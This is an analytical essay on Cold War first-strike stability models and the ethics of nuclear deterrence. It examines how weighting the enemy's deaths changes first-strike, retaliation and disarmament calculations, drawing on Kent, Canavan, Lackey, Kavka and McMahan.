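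*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) calculates how badly a country would fare if it struck first, and compares that with how badly it would fare if it waited and risked an enemy first strike. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, later used a version that is easy to work through by hand.

### The cost of going first and the cost of waiting

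*Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces* (Canavan 1997) models two countries with identical forces. The attacker divides its warheads between the enemy's missiles and "value targets", meaning whatever else the enemy would hate to lose. The first strike lands *F* warheads on value targets. The victim then fires all *S* of its surviving warheads at the attacker's value targets.

The share of value that *x* warheads destroy is

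*D*(*x*) = 1 − e<sup>−*kx*</sup>,

where *k* is 1 divided by the number of value targets. With 1,000 targets, 500 warheads destroy 39 per cent of the value, 1,000 destroy 63 per cent and 2,000 destroy 86 per cent, because later warheads go to less valuable targets or ones already in ruins.

A country that strikes first suffers *D*(*S*) and inflicts *D*(*F*). If it waits and the enemy strikes, it suffers *D*(*F*) and inflicts *D*(*S*). The two costs are

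cost of striking first = [*D*(*S*) + *L*(1 − *D*(*F*))] ÷ (1 + *L*),

cost of waiting = [*D*(*F*) + *L*(1 − *D*(*S*))] ÷ (1 + *L*).

The damage preference, *L*, is how much a country cares about damaging the enemy relative to avoiding damage to itself. The stability index is the cost of striking first divided by the cost of waiting. A country gains almost nothing by striking first when the index is near 1, and a great deal when it is near zero.

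In Canavan's main case, each country has 1,000 missiles with 3 warheads each, and each country has 1,000 value targets. A warhead has a 60 per cent chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at. The attacker sends 70 per cent of its 3,000 warheads at missiles, an average of 2.1 per missile. A missile's chance of surviving is therefore 0.4<sup>2.1</sup>, or about 0.146, which leaves the victim with 146 missiles carrying 438 warheads. The attacker's other 900 warheads hit value targets. So *D*(*F*) is about 0.59 and *D*(*S*) about 0.35. With *L* at 0.5,

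cost of striking first = (0.35 + 0.5 × 0.41) ÷ 1.5 = 0.37,

cost of waiting = (0.59 + 0.5 × 0.65) ÷ 1.5 = 0.61,

and the index is 0.61. Kent multiplied the two countries' ratios together so that one number covered both sides, which in this case gives 0.37.

Canavan's main conclusion was that missiles carrying many warheads are dangerous, because an attacker can destroy three warheads by hitting one missile and so gains by striking first. With one warhead per missile, that advantage disappears and the index rises to about 1. Kent's group found that cutting the number of weapons does little for stability by itself and can reduce it, because the type of weapon and where a country keeps it matter more. In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (1990), Kent and Thaler judged the existing balance robust but thought that nationwide missile defences would generally weaken it.

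None of these conclusions depends much on *L*. In Canavan's main case, raising *L* from zero to 1 moves the index only from 0.60 to 0.61. Going first cuts a country's own damage by 40 per cent and the damage it fails to inflict by 37 per cent, so the index is nearly the same however the analyst weights the two. *L* looks harmless only because nobody tried a value below zero.

### Why sparing the enemy counts as a cost

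Kent set *L* at 0.3, reasoning that a country cares more about protecting itself than about hurting its enemy. If each country destroys 70 per cent of the other's value, each has a cost of 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79. If one of them destroys 90 per cent instead, its own cost falls to 0.73.

Canavan includes the second term because a country wants to keep the ability to do damage so that it can deter attacks. This explains why a government would build the weapons, but it is a weak reason to improve a country's score for the damage it actually does, because by then deterrence has failed. A better reason is that some of the damage protects people, since an enemy whose tanks and arms factories have been destroyed will find it harder to invade its neighbours.

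Kent's list of Soviet value targets, in the RAND memoir, covers the population, war industries, forces that could fight in other regions, and the national leadership. *Limits on Linearity of Missile Allocation Optimization* (Canavan, 1997), which sets *L* at 0.5, calls the targets "military value targets". An *L* of 0.3 puts a single negative weight on a mixture of tanks, factories, officials and children, so it doesn't mean that Kent gave a Soviet child a weight of −0.3. But the formula cannot credit an attacker for destroying the tanks without also crediting the attacker for killing the children.

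Canavan acknowledged that the damage a country suffers and the damage it fails to inflict are "incommensurate", because they fall on different parties, so their sum is not formally a sound basis for either side's decisions. Canavan added them anyway, as a simple convention that puts all the difficulties into the choice of *L*. If the analyst counts damage in deaths, the two terms do have a common unit, but the analyst must still decide how much a death on the other side should count. A positive *L* gives that death a negative weight.

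The sign of *L* matters most when an analyst compares war with peace. The formula can give war the lower cost. In peace a country suffers no damage and inflicts none, so with *L* at 0.3 its cost is 0.3 before the division by 1 + *L*. A war that destroyed 20 per cent of its own value and 90 per cent of the enemy's would cost 0.23 before the same division. Kent wrote that the formula never makes war a benefit, because the lowest possible cost is zero, and that a nuclear exchange would always cost more than neither side using its weapons. HeSet the cost of peace at zero instead of calculating it with the formula. The error does no harm in his own work, which used the index to compare forces and not to decide whether to fight, but it would matter a great deal in software that ranked war against peace.

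Canavan's 2001 report *Variation of Strike Incentives with Damage Preferences* does include a penalty for peace, and it separates military targets from "high value" targets such as cities. A country assigns a value of 1 to its own military targets, *K* to its own cities, and *V* to destroying the enemy's cities. *L* now covers only the enemy's military targets. Doing nothing carries a penalty of *L* + *V*, because the enemy stays undamaged.

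Canavan sets *K* at 2 and *V* at 1, so destroying the enemy's cities is worth half as much as saving one's own. Each side has 2,000 weapons, half of which would survive an attack. With *L* at 0.1, striking first costs about 2.5 and doing nothing costs 1.1, so neither side strikes. As *L* rises to 0.9, the two costs rise to 2.8 and 1.9. Doing nothing still costs less because a war would almost certainly destroy each country's own cities. The harm to the enemy's cities doesn't count in favour of peace. If destroying them counted as just as great a harm as losing one's own, then with *L* at 0.1 and the same targeting, the margin in favour of peace would grow from 1.4 to about 4.4.

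An analyst can reasonably use a positive *L* to describe an adversary's preferences without sharing them. An American analyst who wants to know whether Soviet leaders might strike needs to know what those leaders want, and they may want to hurt the United States. But Kent and Canavan used the same kind of formula for both sides, and a planner who uses *L* from such a model to rank their own options has adopted a preference for hurting the enemy.

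### Counting the other side's losses as a harm

Neither Kent nor Canavan ran the model with equal weights, but the change is simple. Replace the reward for damaging the enemy with a weight *w* on the enemy's damage as a harm, and leave out the division by 1 + *L*, which only changes the scale. Then

cost of striking first = *D*(*S*) + *wD*(*F*),

cost of waiting = *D*(*F*) + *wD*(*S*),

advantage of striking first = (1 − *w*)(*D*(*F*) − *D*(*S*)).

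The same subtraction in the original model gives (1 + *L*)(*D*(*F*) − *D*(*S*)), so *L* is *w* with its sign reversed. At *w* = 1 the advantage is zero, whatever forces the two countries have, because going first moves some of the damage from one country to the other without reducing the total.

Suppose each country has 200 million people and the share of value destroyed equals the share of people killed. A country that strikes first loses 71 million people and kills 119 million. If it waits, those figures are reversed, so 190 million people die either way.

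That result depends on the two countries having the same forces and the same number of people, the attacker's targeting staying fixed, and the victim always retaliating. Unequal populations alone break the tie. Striking first kills 48 million more people in total than waiting does if the enemy has 400 million people, but 24 million fewer if it has 100 million. Equal weighting can therefore favour a first strike, in this example by the larger country.

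The calculation also takes war for granted, when the enemy may never attack. Let *a* be the chance that it will attack a country that waits, and let peace cost whatever the formula gives it. With Canavan's forces and targeting, striking first comes out ahead when

*a* > (*D*(*S*) + *wD*(*F*)) ÷ (*D*(*F*) + *wD*(*S*)).

| Weight on the enemy's damage | Advantage of striking first if war is certain | Chance of attack above which striking first is better |
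|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (*L* = 0.5) | 0.36 | 14% |
| −0.3 (*L* = 0.3) | 0.31 | 36% |
| 0 | 0.24 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 85% |
| 1 | 0 | Never |

The damage preference that hardly moved the stability index now has a large effect. With *L* at 0.5, a 14 per cent chance of attack is enough to justify starting a nuclear war. Once *L* passes about 0.6, striking first scores better than peace even if the enemy would never attack. With equal weights, waiting scores better unless the attack is certain, in which case the two options tie.

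### When the planner can choose the targets

An equal-weight planner would aim all 3,000 warheads at missiles, a pure counterforce strike, rather than use Canavan's targeting. A warhead that destroys a missile may save people, while one that hits a city mostly adds to the dead.

Each enemy missile now has three warheads aimed at it and survives with a probability of 0.4<sup>3</sup>, or 0.064. That leaves the enemy 64 missiles with 192 warheads, and *D*(*S*) falls from 0.35 to 0.17. The strike also kills people who live near the missiles or downwind of them. This collateral damage, as a share of one country's population, is *c*. The strike's total damage is 0.17 + *c*.

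Waiting costs 0.59 if the enemy attacks with Canavan's targeting and the planner then holds fire, leaving aside whether retaliation could be justified. So striking first costs fewer lives when

*a* > (0.17 + *c*) ÷ 0.59.

If the strike killed nobody by accident, it would save lives on balance whenever the chance of attack exceeded 29 per cent. A planner who ignored foreign deaths would use the same threshold however many people the fallout killed abroad. If every life counts the same, the threshold rises to 46 per cent when *c* is 0.1 and to 80 per cent when *c* is 0.3. When *c* is above 0.42, the strike would not save lives on balance even if an attack were certain.

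Official estimates suggest that *c* would be large. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962) forecast that a Soviet first strike on military targets alone would kill 56 million Americans, more than a quarter of the population. Adding cities and industry to the targets raised the toll to 75 million, so most of these deaths would occur even if cities and industry were spared, at least with the ground-level explosions assumed in the table. A later Pentagon study implies that a full shelter programme would reduce the deaths from a 6,400-megaton attack on military targets from about 30 per cent of Americans to 10 per cent. If a strike on the other side's missiles did similar harm, the threshold would lie between 46 and 80 per cent.

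Deaths in other countries also belong in *c*. In the 1962 table, the attack on military targets also kills 85 million West Europeans. Adding the American deaths brings the total to 141 million, or 0.7 of a population of 200 million, far above the 0.42 at which the case for striking first disappears.

The threshold also depends on how well the weapons work. If a warhead has a 40 per cent chance of destroying a missile instead of 60, the figure without collateral damage rises from 29 to 80 per cent. If each side also has 500 warheads hidden at sea and fires them all at value targets, it rises to 66 per cent. A country that would retaliate against cities anyway has a lower threshold, 18 per cent without collateral damage, because it has more deaths to avoid by going first. Counting the fallout from the enemy's attack on missile sites would also lower the threshold slightly.

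So equal weighting narrows the case for striking first but does not eliminate it. The remaining case depends on *a*, the chance that the enemy will attack, which nobody can measure in a crisis. A planner who strikes when that chance is exactly 46 per cent will, more often than not, start a war that would not otherwise have happened. The enemy's leaders may also be estimating the chance that the planner's side will attack, and preparations to strike first would raise their estimate. The danger arises when at least one government values lives unequally, or when the other suspects that it does. If both were known to weight every death equally, neither would aim at cities, and a first strike would only add deaths.

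This is also why the stability index is still useful to someone who weights lives equally. At *w* = 1, striking first has no advantage in the symmetric case for any kind of missile, so an equal-weight calculation with fixed targeting can't show that missiles with three warheads are more dangerous than missiles with one. The index can show this because it allows for leaders who put their own country first.

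### The study that counted American survivors

Kent had earlier run a study that measured success mainly by the number of American survivors. In 1964 he led a study for Harold Brown, the Pentagon's head of research, of how far the United States could limit the damage from a Soviet attack, and at what price. *Damage Limiting* (Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1964), released that January, compares shelters, missile defences, bomber defences and strikes on Soviet missiles.

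If 400 Soviet missiles hit American cities, 30 per cent of Americans would survive without any civil defence. Spending $5.8 billion on fallout shelters would raise that to 52 per cent. In a projected population of 210 million, the shelters would save 46 million people at about $126 each. Blast shelters in the 22 largest urban areas would save another 13 million at around $830 each. These figures assume that the war happens. If the chance of war is 1 per cent, the fallout shelters cost $12,600 for each life they could be expected to save, still far below the $270,000 minimum that Carlson had inferred for an Air Force pilot the year before.

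Kent's team worked out with the same care how Soviet leaders could best protect their own people. But the American analysis counted Soviet survivors as a loss, because anything that saved Soviet citizens reduced the destruction that the United States could be sure of inflicting. The Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964), the follow-up that September, notes that Soviet "damage limiting" is the same problem as American "assured destruction".

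In the September study, if each country spends 1.5 times as much on limiting damage as the other spends on causing it, about 84 per cent of Americans and 57 per cent of Soviet citizens survive. The analysts called this a significant American advantage. When they left out American defences against submarines and priced existing American forces as if they were new, the figures became 78 and 67 per cent, and they described the United States as still somewhat better off.

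Equal weighting reverses that preference. Each survival figure describes a separate war, in which that country strikes first and the other retaliates against its cities. If the two wars are equally likely, and only the deaths in these figures count, the 84 and 57 per cent outcome means an average of 69 million deaths, and the 78 and 67 per cent outcome means 63 million. Under the second outcome, 13 million more Americans die in one war and 24 million fewer Soviet citizens die in the other, so it is the better outcome if a Soviet life is given more than 0.52 of the weight of an American one. The two outcomes reflect different ways of doing the calculation, not policies that anybody could choose between, but they show how much the meaning of "advantage" depends on the weight given to each side's lives.

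Weighting every death equally does not mean preferring equal damage to both countries. The January study includes graphs of the attacks that would destroy equal shares of both countries, with a warning not to treat "Equal Damage" as a measure of merit. Someone who weights every death equally would agree, because a war that kills 60 per cent of each population is far worse than one that kills 10 per cent of one and 40 per cent of the other.

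One-sided counting also affected what the analysts recommended buying. The September study found that if the Soviet Union spent $10 million on missile defence, the United States could cancel the effect with about $7 million of new submarine missiles. For a planner who considers only lives and counts them equally, spending money to stop Soviet defences from saving people makes sense only if the threat to kill those people prevents a war.

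Kent was still counting this way in 1991, when a general asked how a small Soviet missile defence would affect the American war plan. According to the RAND memoir, Kent imagined 1,000 warheads aimed at 1,000 targets containing people and industry, and measured the targets' worth in "erdels", an invented unit with no meaning. A defence that stopped 140 warheads would save 140 erdels, making the plan 14 per cent less effective. Adding 400 decoys would cut the loss to 11 per cent, and 800 would cut it to just under 9. Kent recommended decoys, which was a reasonable answer for a planner asked only whether the war plan would still work, but the decoys would make the plan more effective by killing people the defence would otherwise have saved.

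The 1964 study did not lead to a large programme of shelters and defences. The planners estimated that keeping 70 per cent of Americans alive would cost $28 billion. They also found that the United States would have to spend about $2 for every dollar the Soviet Union spent on more missiles to stay at that level, and probably $6 to stay at 90 per cent. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought that the United States would probably lose such a race, and that critics would point to the 60 million dead in a plan that "worked". He wanted a treaty to limit defences instead. His reasoning holds however much Soviet lives count, because defences that the other side can cheaply overwhelm save few people in either country.

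### A minimum number of deaths

The Pentagon had largely given up on protecting Americans directly and relied instead on assured destruction. According to an account quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, this standard required American forces to be able to destroy 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and 50 per cent of Soviet industry. The defence secretary set these figures by judgment, and the president and Congress accepted them.

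Unlike a casualty cut-off, this standard set a minimum number of deaths. Pentagon analysts calculated that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million people, or 15 per cent of the population, and destroy 59 per cent of industry. This more than met the standard for industry but not the one for deaths, so planners who took both minimums literally would have had to add enough warheads to kill at least another 12 million people.

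Officials wanted Soviet leaders to believe that those people would die in a war, so that nobody would start one. They did not want the deaths themselves, and the standard gave no credit for deaths beyond the minimum. Someone who weighted all lives equally could accept such a threat if it prevented enough deaths, but would look for the least deadly threat that still worked and would want to know why destroying half of Soviet industry was not enough.

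## Nuclear deterrence when every death counts the same

A country that practises nuclear deterrence tries to prevent an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat may save many lives, but if it fails and the country carries it out, many more people die, most of them on the other side. In 1982 the philosopher Douglas Lackey asked whether the United States was right to make this threat, and tried to answer by counting Soviet deaths the same as American ones.

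Lackey (1985) restates the argument in *Immoral Risks*. It compares the most likely nuclear war under two American policies. If the United States keeps its deterrent, the likely war is two-sided. If it disarms unilaterally, giving up its nuclear weapons whatever the Soviet Union does, the likely war is a one-sided Soviet attack. Lackey estimated that the two-sided war would kill at least 15 times as many people. If *p*<sub>D</sub> is the chance of a two-sided war under deterrence and *p*<sub>U</sub> the chance of an attack after disarmament, deterrence costs fewer lives only if

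15*p*<sub>D</sub> < *p*<sub>U</sub>.

Lackey did not believe that deterrence made war 15 times less likely, and concluded that the American policy of the time was wrong.

Suppose, for example, that the one-sided attack would kill 10 million people and the two-sided war 150 million.

| Chance of war under deterrence | Chance of attack after disarmament | Expected deaths under deterrence | Expected deaths after disarmament | Fewer deaths |
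|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 150,000 | 200,000 | Deterrence |
| 1% | 5% | 1.5 million | 500,000 | Disarmament |
| 1% | 15% | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | Equal |
| 1% | 40% | 1.5 million | 4 million | Deterrence |
| 10% | 100% | 15 million | 10 million | Disarmament |

Once the chance of war under deterrence passes 1 in 15, disarmament leads to fewer expected deaths, even if it makes an attack certain. A 1 in 15 chance over 30 years is about 1 in 435 a year. The superpowers have not fought a nuclear war in the 44 years since Lackey wrote, but this is weak evidence that the risk was lower, because even at 1 in 435 a year there was a 90 per cent chance of avoiding war for that long.

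The ratio of 15 depends on giving Soviet and American lives equal weight. Suppose the two-sided war kills 70 million Americans and 80 million Soviet citizens, and the one-sided attack kills 10 million Americans and no Soviet citizens. With a weight of *w* on each Soviet life, deterrence has to make war 7 + 8*w* times less likely. The factor is 15 with equal weights and 7 if Soviet lives count for nothing. If a planner counts enemy losses as a gain, with Kent's damage preference of 0.3 (*w* = −0.3), it is 4.6.

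### What the count leaves out

Lackey's figure holds only if an attack on a disarmed country would be fairly small. McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, gives a reason to expect this. A disarmed United States would not threaten Soviet missiles, so the Soviet Union would have no defensive reason to attack. Its most plausible remaining purpose would be to force a surrender, which might take only a few strikes. If the Soviet Union instead killed 70 million Americans, as in the invented two-sided war, the ratio would fall to about 2, and deterrence would only have to cut the chance of war by a little more than half.

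Gregory Kavka and Russell Hardin published replies to Lackey in 1983. In his work on deterrence, Kavka treats disarmament as dangerous mainly because the Soviet Union might come to dominate the world through nuclear blackmail, getting its way by threatening an attack. Domination would lead to deaths, through political killings for instance, and an equal-weight count should include them. But it would also take away people's freedom, and no weight on deaths can represent that loss.

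An analyst who wants to include freedom has to decide how many deaths would be as bad as losing it. In the case where war has a 1 per cent chance under deterrence and an attack has a 5 per cent chance after disarmament, disarmament saves a million lives in expectation. If it also raises the chance of Soviet domination by 10 percentage points, the two policies tie when domination is as bad as 10 million deaths, and deterrence is better when domination is worse than that.

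Disarmament would raise the risk of blackmail, but it is uncertain by how much. McMahan concedes that the increase might be significant, but thinks the Soviet Union would have other reasons to hold back. The United States could rearm, frightened countries elsewhere could build their own weapons, and a conquered America would be nearly impossible to control. Ruiz and Preble (2026) argue in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* that people who want nuclear superiority confuse deterring an enemy with coercing one. Weapons that are good for preventing an attack may be much less useful for forcing a surrender. But their argument concerns two armed countries, and a disarmed country would be easier to coerce.

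Deterrence may also prevent conventional wars. According to Weiner (2023), the Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy, credits deterrence with a significant fall in deaths from war. If deterrence lowered the chance of a conventional war that would kill 20 million people from 10 per cent to 5, it would save a million lives in expectation, again enough to make the two policies tie.

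McMahan answers that strong conventional forces can prevent an invasion by making it likely to fail. The European members of NATO could afford such forces because their combined economy was much larger than that of the Soviet Union and its allies. This answer is good for Western Europe in 1986 but poor for a small country next to a large nuclear-armed neighbour.

The comparison is also too narrow, because it has only two options. A third is mutual disarmament, which is in the title of Hardin's reply, *Unilateral versus Mutual Disarmament*. Kavka (1987), in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, defends a fourth, minimum deterrence, and considers it far better on utilitarian grounds than what the superpowers were doing. Lackey attacked deterrence "in its present form", so he and Kavka could both be right. If minimum deterrence kept the chance of war at 1 per cent but cut the deaths in a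 war to 30 million, expected deaths would be 300,000, fewer than under disarmament with a 5 per cent chance of attack. If the smaller force were easier to destroy, and the chance of war rose to 2 per cent, expected deaths would be 600,000 and disarmament would again be better.

### A small chance of the worse disaster

Nobody knows any of these percentages. Kavka proposed a rule, which McMahan quotes, for choosing between deterrence and disarmament without them. His *Disaster Avoidance Principle* applies when people can rank the possible disasters by severity and likelihood but have no reliable numbers for either. Under this principle, it is rational to pick the option with the lowest chance of any disaster. Kavka thought that nuclear war was less likely under deterrence than Soviet domination would be after disarmament, so the rule favoured deterrence, even though war was the worse disaster.

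This rule is sensible when the disasters are about equally bad, but much harder to defend when one could be many times worse. Suppose deterrence has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a war that kills 150 million people, and disarmament has a 20 per cent chance of leading to domination that kills 10 million, but the people choosing don't know these figures. Kavka's rule favours deterrence, even though deterrence has an expected death toll of 7.5 million, compared with 2 million for disarmament.

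McMahan points out that the rule might not favour deterrence anyway, because each policy carries some risk of both disasters. Suppose deterrence has a 5 per cent chance of war and a 5 per cent chance of domination, while disarmament has a 1 per cent chance of war and an 8 per cent chance of domination. Domination after disarmament is likelier than war under deterrence, as Kavka assumed, yet the total risk is lower with disarmament (9 per cent) than with deterrence (10 per cent). Defenders of deterrence can't easily dismiss the risk of domination under their own policy, since many warned that small weaknesses in the American arsenal would let the Soviet Union coerce the United States.

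Lackey was less willing to excuse ignorance. In his later *Reply to Perkins*, he argues that a utilitarian should care about the actual chance of harm, not what the person making the threat believes it to be. He adds that people have a duty to collect information about the risks they create. This is a fair demand, but a government can collect only so much information about a kind of war that has never happened.

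McMahan's own argument for disarmament needs no exact probabilities. It holds that one policy is better than another if it lowers the chance of a very bad outcome without raising the chance of a much less bad one by significantly more, as long as its other effects don't outweigh the gain. McMahan then argues that nuclear war is the much worse outcome for nearly everyone:

- Most Americans and their allies would die in a war but would find life under Soviet domination worth living. Someone who preferred death could still choose it under domination, whereas the dead in a war would have had no choice.
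- The survivors would probably live under an authoritarian government anyway.
- Soviet citizens would obviously be worse off, and people in neutral countries probably would be too.
- Future generations would lose most of all if the war caused human extinction. McMahan thinks this unlikely, but a large war would still leave fewer people with worse lives.

He also thinks deterrence makes war fairly likely. It encourages both sides to build accurate weapons useful for a first strike, and to race each other for new technology. It risks one side mistaking a false alarm for an attack, gives other countries a reason to get nuclear weapons, and keeps each side afraid of the other. If one side disarmed, most of these dangers would be smaller.

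The weakest step is the claim that disarmament would not raise the chance of domination by significantly more than it lowered the chance of war. McMahan calls the size of the rise in the chance of domination a matter of speculation. If the chance of war under deterrence is only 1 per cent, disarmament can't lower it by more than one percentage point, while the chance of domination could rise by ten. McMahan accepts that the argument would be less likely to succeed if war under deterrence were very improbable. It may still succeed if war is bad enough, and any real chance of extinction would make war enormously worse for someone who counts future people. But a rule that compares only the changes in probability can't show how much worse than domination war has to be.

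### The trouble with retaliating

A war becomes two-sided only if the country attacked decides to retaliate. Suppose a surprise attack has just killed 100 million people, and retaliating against the enemy's cities would kill another 100 million and save nobody. A leader who counts every life equally would not order it. Nor would a leader who gave the enemy's citizens a weight of 0.01, because when retaliation saves nobody, any positive weight is enough to rule it out. Only a leader who gave them a weight of zero or less, or who wanted revenge, would have no objection.

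An enemy who knows this will not fear retaliation, so the threat may fail to prevent the attack. Counting lives equally could therefore lead to more deaths.

Even a small chance of retaliation can deter an enemy, though. Suppose its leaders would accept losing a million of their own people to win, and retaliation would kill 50 million. If they think the chance of retaliation is above 2 per cent, the expected deaths are more than they would accept. Boyd (2016) quotes McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, who thought leaders would recognise in advance that a decision that lost them even one city was "a catastrophic blunder". Kavka agrees that the cautious leaders of the 1980s were easy to deter, but he worries about reckless leaders and how long other countries might take to recognise them, as happened with Hitler.

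Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, describes the worst version of the problem, which he calls a *special deterrent situation*. It has four features:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust attack, a defender probably has to intend to retaliate against innocent people. A bluff would probably fail.
2. The intention would very probably prevent the attack.
3. The amounts of harm are very large, and the harm from retaliating is roughly equal to the harm from the attack or smaller. In the 1987 version, Kavka requires instead that a utilitarian calculation strongly favour having the intention.
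4. If the attack came anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Suppose a nuclear attack would kill 100 million people and retaliation would kill another 100 million. If the threatened country does not intend to retaliate, the chance of an attack is 20 per cent, so the expected death toll is 20 million. If it does intend to retaliate, the chance falls to 1 per cent, but an attack would then lead to 200 million deaths, so the expected toll is 2 million. Counting every death the same therefore strongly favours forming the intention to retaliate, even though it would also forbid anyone to act on that intention.

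Kavka draws three paradoxes from this. It can be right to intend an act that would be wrong to carry out. A rational and morally good person can't form that intention, because they know they would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. It can therefore be right for such a person to try to become worse, for example through re-education that makes them value revenge.

Kavka illustrates the difficulty with a rich eccentric who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you very sick for a day. You would get the money in the morning, before you had to drink, and would then have no reason to drink. If you can foresee this, it is hard to see how you could intend at midnight to drink the toxin.

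The philosopher David Gauthier rejects the paradox, arguing that if it is rational to adopt a plan that includes retaliating, it is also rational to retaliate. Kavka replies that a trait can benefit someone without being rational. If a billionaire gave fortunes to everyone with some foolish habit, it might be rational to acquire the habit, but the habit would still be foolish. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, agrees with Kavka that forming an intention to retaliate and retaliating are different actions that need separate judgments. Someone who counts deaths should side with Kavka and Lewis, because forming the intention prevents deaths, while retaliating after an attack only adds to them.

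### Making the threat believable

One solution is to take the decision away from the person who would refuse to retaliate. Kavka mentions giving control to people known to want revenge, or to a machine programmed to retaliate automatically. A leader who weighs all lives equally could support this before an attack while knowing they would want to stop the retaliation once an attack came.

Such a machine might also fire by mistake. If a false launch started a war that killed 200 million people, the machine in the last example would be no better than making no threat once the chance of a false launch reached 9 per cent. It also could not detect a chance to end the war.

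A leader could bluff instead. McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, imagines a head of state who alone can release nuclear weapons, would never use them, and can keep this secret from everyone. Bluffing would almost certainly prevent an attack and could not lead to retaliation. McMahan thinks the leader has a duty to bluff, and considers it absurd to object that bluffing is dishonest.

In practice, deterrence depends on a long chain of command. If everybody in it were bluffing, the enemy would probably find out, so the crews who launch the missiles must be willing to fire. Kavka thinks a country can intend to retaliate even when its leaders have not made up their minds, if it has the weapons and the plans and would probably use them. Also, a president who privately decides never to retaliate may not be the person giving orders after an attack has destroyed the capital.

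Visible hesitation can be worse than a firm threat. McMahan compares two invented countries. Sinceria's leaders intend to retaliate if attacked, while Incertia's leaders have deliberately left the question open for moral reasons, and their enemy senses the doubt. Suppose Sinceria has a 1 per cent chance of being attacked and a 95 per cent chance of retaliating if it is, while the figures for Incertia are 10 per cent and 50 per cent. If the attack and the retaliation would each kill 100 million people, the expected deaths are about 2 million for Sinceria and 15 million for Incertia. Incertia is also about five times as likely to use its own weapons.

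A more promising answer is to threaten only strikes that would be worth carrying out. After a first attack, the enemy may still have missiles it hasn't fired. Suppose there is an even chance that it will fire them, killing 40 million people, and that a counterforce strike would destroy four fifths of them but kill 10 million people nearby. If the harm falls in proportion to the missiles destroyed, the strike saves 16 million lives in expectation, more than the 10 million it takes. A leader who weighs all lives equally would order it, so the threat is believable without any commitment or bluff. If the chance that the enemy will fire again is one in four, the strike saves only 8 million lives in expectation, and the same leader would hold back.

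Lewis thinks replies of this kind provide "deterrence galore". Attacking only missiles would still do dreadful damage, because the enemy has not kept its weapons away from its people, and it would also destroy weapons the enemy would want to keep. America's far smaller arsenal of the late 1940s had seemed enough to deter Stalin. The enemy also can't be sure that an angry country would stick to its plan rather than do something worse.

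Kavka is less confident. If a country announces that it will attack only military and economic targets far from cities, the enemy can move its most valuable targets into cities. If the leaders keep the policy secret, the crews and the public still believe they are part of a threat against civilians. Kavka's deeper concern is that a milder threat may fail to deter more often. If it raises the chance of war enough, it could increase the danger even to the enemy civilians it is supposed to spare.

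Lewis also rejects the assumption that a leader could know retaliation was useless. After a large attack, a president would have only a rough idea of what the enemy had hit and what it had left, and would not know whether there was still a country to protect. A limited reply might disarm the enemy, or persuade it to stop before it destroyed everything. It might also provoke an attack that would not have happened otherwise. Lewis concludes that some kind of counterattack might well be right, so real deterrence doesn't involve Kavka's paradox. He still thinks an all-out salvo against cities could never be right, and hopes nobody intends one.

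This weakens the paradox considerably, but a leader could misuse the argument. Almost any reply might shorten the war, so a leader who wants revenge can always claim to be trying to save lives. Equal weighting requires an estimate of how many people the reply would save and how many it would kill, and during a nuclear war both figures would be little more than guesses.

### When only one side counts lives equally

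Suppose one government weighs all lives equally and its rival cares only about its own people. The first government would not attack its rival's cities, either to start a war or in revenge. Whether it should tell its rival this depends on why the rival might attack.

A rival that fears an attack might strike first. One of McMahan's arguments for disarmament is that the rival would lose this reason to attack if it learned it was safe. But a rival that wants something might attack because it has learned that nobody will retaliate.

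The government would not bomb cities in revenge whether or not it publishes its weights, so if every attack would kill the same number of people, only the chance of attack matters. Suppose that, while the weights are secret, there is a 3 per cent chance of an attack out of fear and a 1 per cent chance of an attack for gain. If publishing them lowers the chance of an attack out of fear to 1 per cent but raises the chance of an attack for gain to 6, the total rises from 4 per cent to 7, and the government should keep them secret. If the chance of an attack for gain rises only to 2 per cent, the total falls to 3, and the government should publish.

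The government doesn't have to reveal everything, though. It can build forces that show it won't strike first, such as weapons that can survive an attack but are poor at destroying missiles, and say nothing about what it would do after an attack. This would reassure a frightened rival and give a greedy one little encouragement.

Secrecy is hard for a democracy because, as McMahan notes, politicians can't run for office on a promise to bluff, and voters who want their government to count foreign lives equally will expect it to say so. A democratic government that openly counted lives equally would have to rely mostly on threats it would want to carry out, such as a retaliatory strike on missiles the rival hasn't yet fired. It would also need enough of its weapons to survive a first strike, and some way to respond if the rival moved missiles into cities to exploit its restraint.

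### Counting deaths and intending them

Many religious and philosophical critics of deterrence object less to the expected number of deaths than to the intention to kill civilians. They argue that using nuclear weapons in the ways deterrence requires would be wrong, and that it is wrong to intend a wrongful act, even if the intention is conditional on being attacked. Because deterrence requires that intention, they conclude that deterrence is wrong. McMahan sets out this argument before criticising it.

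This argument and equal weighting both rule out a vengeful strike on cities, but they differ on many of the cases above. In a special deterrent situation, equal weighting favours forming the intention, while the argument condemns it. The argument also condemns Sinceria but not Incertia, although Incertia puts far more lives at risk. If it applies to the missile crews' intentions, it also condemns the policy of McMahan's secretly bluffing leader, although that leader endangers almost nobody.

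McMahan thinks supporters of the argument face a dilemma. If the ban on the intention is absolute, then running a successful deterrent is just as wrong as burning cities, which hardly anyone believes. America's Catholic bishops, for example, condemned the intention to kill innocent people but gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance". If the ban is not absolute, good enough consequences can override it, and the number of deaths matters after all.

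He suggests a better objection, that citizens should not support a policy that risks mass killing in their name. The size of the risk matters here, as it does under equal weighting. But the objection is based on a duty not to kill, whereas equal weighting means minimising deaths, whoever does the killing. The two would conflict if disarming made a country less likely to kill foreigners but raised the expected total number of deaths.

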